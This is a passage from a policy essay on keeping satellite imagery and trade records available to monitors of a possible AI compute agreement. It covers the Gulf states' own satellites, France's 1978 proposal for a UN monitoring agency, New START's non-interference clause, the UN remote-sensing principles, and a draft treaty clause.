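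Monitors planning for a loss of access should count Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 as one source, because the EU owns both. The EU already delays data from both for two zones, and its decision on the Gulf of Oman has no end date.

### The Gulf states' search for their own satellites

During the 2026 war, the Gulf states learned that American companies could withhold images of damage on Gulf territory. The United Arab Emirates was the best prepared. Kelevitch reports that the Abu Dhabi company Space42 has had five radar satellites fully operational since June, with a resolution of 25 cm. It launched the first in August 2024. The UAE decides what the satellites image, and the US government can't switch them off.

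Saudi Arabia had much less imaging capacity, and its two dedicated imaging satellites date from 2018. On 7 August 2026 it signed a defense pact with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites. Turkey's Göktürk-1 has a resolution of 0.7 m, and Pakistan launched five satellites between January 2025 and April 2026. Kelevitch infers that Riyadh also wanted images, but the announcement focused on Turkey's army, Pakistan's nuclear weapons and Saudi oil. If Riyadh did want images, it passed over the UAE's sharper radar satellites because the two countries are rivals.

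Kelevitch argues that the Gulf states have only changed whom they depend on. Space42 made its satellites with the Finnish company ICEYE, and they are assembled and tested in Abu Dhabi but not yet designed there. European companies built Turkey's Göktürk-1 satellite, and Chinese rockets launched all of Pakistan's satellites.

The dependence is real, but its form has changed more than the argument implies. An image vendor can stop deliveries within a day. A manufacturer can't easily disable a satellite that a customer controls, but it can refuse to supply replacements, which would hurt the customer only as the existing satellites wore out. Kelevitch treats the EU's delay over the Gulf of Oman as a warning about Finland, but that decision applied to the EU's own satellites, not to exports. Saudi Arabia's position is weaker than the UAE's because Turkey would still decide each day whose orders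 came first.

Owning satellites is also expensive. Marlan Space of Abu Dhabi is investing $1 billion with Loft Orbital in a constellation of 50 satellites, or $20 million per satellite (Pérez Molina, 2026, *The UAE Is Building its AI satellite constellation*). For comparison, all the space budgets in the Middle East and North Africa totaled $2.5 billion in 2025 (KPMG, cited in Hancock, 2026, *UAE prioritises satellites as strategic space asset*). The constellation will also deepen the UAE's reliance on French and American partners.

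New owners can also become vendors. Marlan's subsidiary Orbitworks has already sold capacity to the French space agency, according to *UAE’s space industry expands with more private satellites* (Dudley, 2026). This gives outside monitors another possible supplier, though it probably wouldn't sell them revealing pictures of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

### France's proposal for a monitoring agency

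If many states owned the satellites together, no single government could withhold the images. French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed such a body, the International Satellite Monitoring Agency, to the United Nations in May 1978, when only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph any place they chose. Under the French government's memorandum (1978), the UN agency would check disarmament agreements, help investigate crises, and grow in three stages. Experts from 13 countries estimated the costs in the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981).

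| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost in 1980 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre to interpret other states' images | $8 million, plus $25–30 million a year |
| 2 | Its own receiving stations | $6–8 million per station, plus about $2 million a year |
| 3 | Its own satellites | about $1 billion for three |

These figures come from *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987), a history of the proposal. The experts found no legal obstacle and estimated that even the full system would cost well under one percent of world military spending each year.

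Most governments liked the idea. In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study it, with the United States and the Soviet Union among the 18 abstentions. When the UN asked members for their views, 38 replied, and only the United States and Cuba disapproved. The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It said that members would struggle to agree on who controlled the data, that analysts might need information from many other sources to interpret the images, and that the parties to a treaty could verify it best themselves. According to Dorn, the Soviet Union objected that the agency would monitor states without any link to disarmament, and it voted against the proposal in 1982.

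Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA in 1978, later explained the American position more simply: "We wanted exclusive control over the data". By 1985 he thought the policy had been a mistake. His account is believable because he was admitting a selfish motive. Still, the practical objections had some merit, since an agency with well over a hundred members could easily have deadlocked over a sensitive picture.

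The proposal was also weak because, in its first stage, the agency would have relied on images from the United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments most opposed to creating it. It would have needed the accused state's consent to investigate a suspected violation unless the Security Council acted, and both superpowers could veto Council action. In October 1983 the secretary-general reported that members would first have to agree on a legal framework, but no government took that step.

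France went on to build the SPOT satellites with Sweden and Belgium and sold their images commercially. Dorn (1986), in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, suggested that a UN centre could start by interpreting such images. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, wanted to revive the agency France had proposed, using both civil and military satellites. An AI agency could start with commercial images today, without asking a superpower for spy-satellite images. France's plan would not have helped newsrooms, because the agency could have used its images only for its own tasks. To help them, an AI agency would need a rule that let it publish its images.

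### Equivalent remedies for trade records

Monitors can protect themselves against the loss of trade records in similar ways, but each method has a weakness that its satellite equivalent lacks.

| Remedy | Equivalent for trade records | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Records from both ends of a route and from transit countries | Vendors may copy the same customs source |
| Guaranteed access | A promise to keep publishing a set of records | A vendor can't deliver what customs stops releasing |
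| Archive | Copies of shipment records and company filings | Publishing them may be a crime, as it can be in India |
| Less detailed fallback | Official totals and mirror statistics | The totals contain no company names |
| Own source | Declarations of chip transfers to an agency | Smugglers won't declare their shipments |

Two vendors of Malaysian import data count as one source, because Malaysia could cut off both. For real protection, a monitor would have to buy records from Taiwan, Malaysia and the next likely destination, and some of those records may not be for sale. Trade records stay useful longer than satellite images. A list of who imported servers in 2024 would still be useful if an investigator found one of those servers in Shanghai two years later.

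An agency could also collect its own data by having each party report large transfers of AI chips, with serial numbers. Inspectors would then compare the reports with the equipment in data centers. Manufacturers already know what they ship, so most of the cost would come from checking the reports. The replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case show why inspectors would have to test the machines as well as read their labels.

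### Clauses that protect a party's own satellites

Arms control treaties have protected monitoring satellites since 1972. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, traces the practice to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a companion agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. New START uses nearly the same wording (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). In Article X, each side promises "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other, which include spy satellites, and not to use concealment that impedes such verification.

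Article X protects only the parties' own means of verification. It isn't clear that a newspaper's order from a commercial vendor counts as a national means of verification, or that refusing to sell an image counts as interference. The treaty also kept much of its data from outsiders. The parties could publish total numbers of missiles and warheads, but both had to agree before either could publish site diagrams or coordinates.

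The ban on concealment does not apply to cover or concealment at bases for intercontinental missiles, or to shelters that protect weapons from the environment. An exception for shelters in an AI agreement would leave a serious gap, because a roof that keeps rain off the cooling fans would also hide the equipment that analysts count.

The promises lasted because each side depended on them. The United States and Russia get most of their verification information from their own satellites and other technical means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Either could have responded to interference in kind, but a newsroom has no way to retaliate. The promises also ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the longest term its text allowed.

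### The UN principles on remote sensing

The UN General Assembly's *Principles relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* (1986) give the photographed country a claim to the data. Under Principle XII, this "sensed State" shall have access to images of its territory as soon as they exist, "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms". It can also ask for analysis held by other states that take part in remote sensing. Satellite operators don't have to ask for the country's consent before taking images, though some states had wanted the principles to require it.

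The UN General Assembly's principles on remote sensing define the term narrowly, as observation to improve the management of natural resources, land use and environmental protection. Kuwait could have cited Principle XII in 2026 to request images of its damaged ports, but the United States could have replied that images of an attack fall outside the definition. It also regards the principles as recommendations without legal force, although some space lawyers argue that parts of them have become binding customary law.

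Private companies now take many of the satellite images. Andem (2001), in *Protection of the Sovereign Rights of the Sensed States*, observed that states were by then only indirectly involved in remote sensing. Principle XIV makes a state responsible for its private operators, so a government can't avoid the principles by leaving the work to a company.

For an AI agreement, the greater problem is that Principle XII would help only the country being imaged. It would help China, for example, obtain images of its own data centers, perhaps to show that it had complied. An agreement would have to extend the same access to every party, and to the public if newsrooms were to benefit.

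### A clause for an AI agreement

A clause that combined the two models might read as follows:

1. No Party shall restrict the collection, sale or publication of commercial images of a computing site under this Agreement, whether by order, informal request, contract condition or exclusive purchase.
2. No Party shall cover cooling or power equipment at such a site in a way that impedes observation from above.
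3. A Party may delay images of a mapped area for up to 14 days to protect people from attack. It shall publish the area, the reason and the end date within 24 hours. Only the Agreement's commission may extend the delay.
4. Each Party shall publish monthly trade statistics for AI chips and servers, and shall release the shipment records, with company names, within six months.

The first paragraph lists four methods because a ban on formal orders alone would have changed nothing in 2001 or 2026. A 14-day delay would hardly harm construction monitoring. The fourth paragraph would require new product codes because the current ones don't separate AI servers from ordinary computers.

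Governments would have good reasons to refuse. The campus in Abu Dhabi is near an air base that hosts American troops, and the Pentagon would not want a treaty to restrict when it could hide that base. A 14-day delay also wouldn't protect anything that can't move, including the data center. Company names in shipment records would reveal customers to competitors, and the United States keeps its own air cargo records secret. The two strongest AI powers would gain little, because both have spy satellites.

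Compliance would be hard to check as well. An official can make an informal request by telephone, and a vendor that agrees can call the result company policy. A party that promised never to make such requests could break its promise with little risk.

The United States and China have some room to bargain because each could open up data the other wants. The United States has more influence over the companies that sell high-resolution satellite images, while China controls the tenders, loan filings and company records that show where chips end up. If they were unwilling to do that, they might still accept a duty to publish the area, reason and end date of any restriction. Governments could continue to withhold images, but monitors would know which ones were missing and when to expect them.
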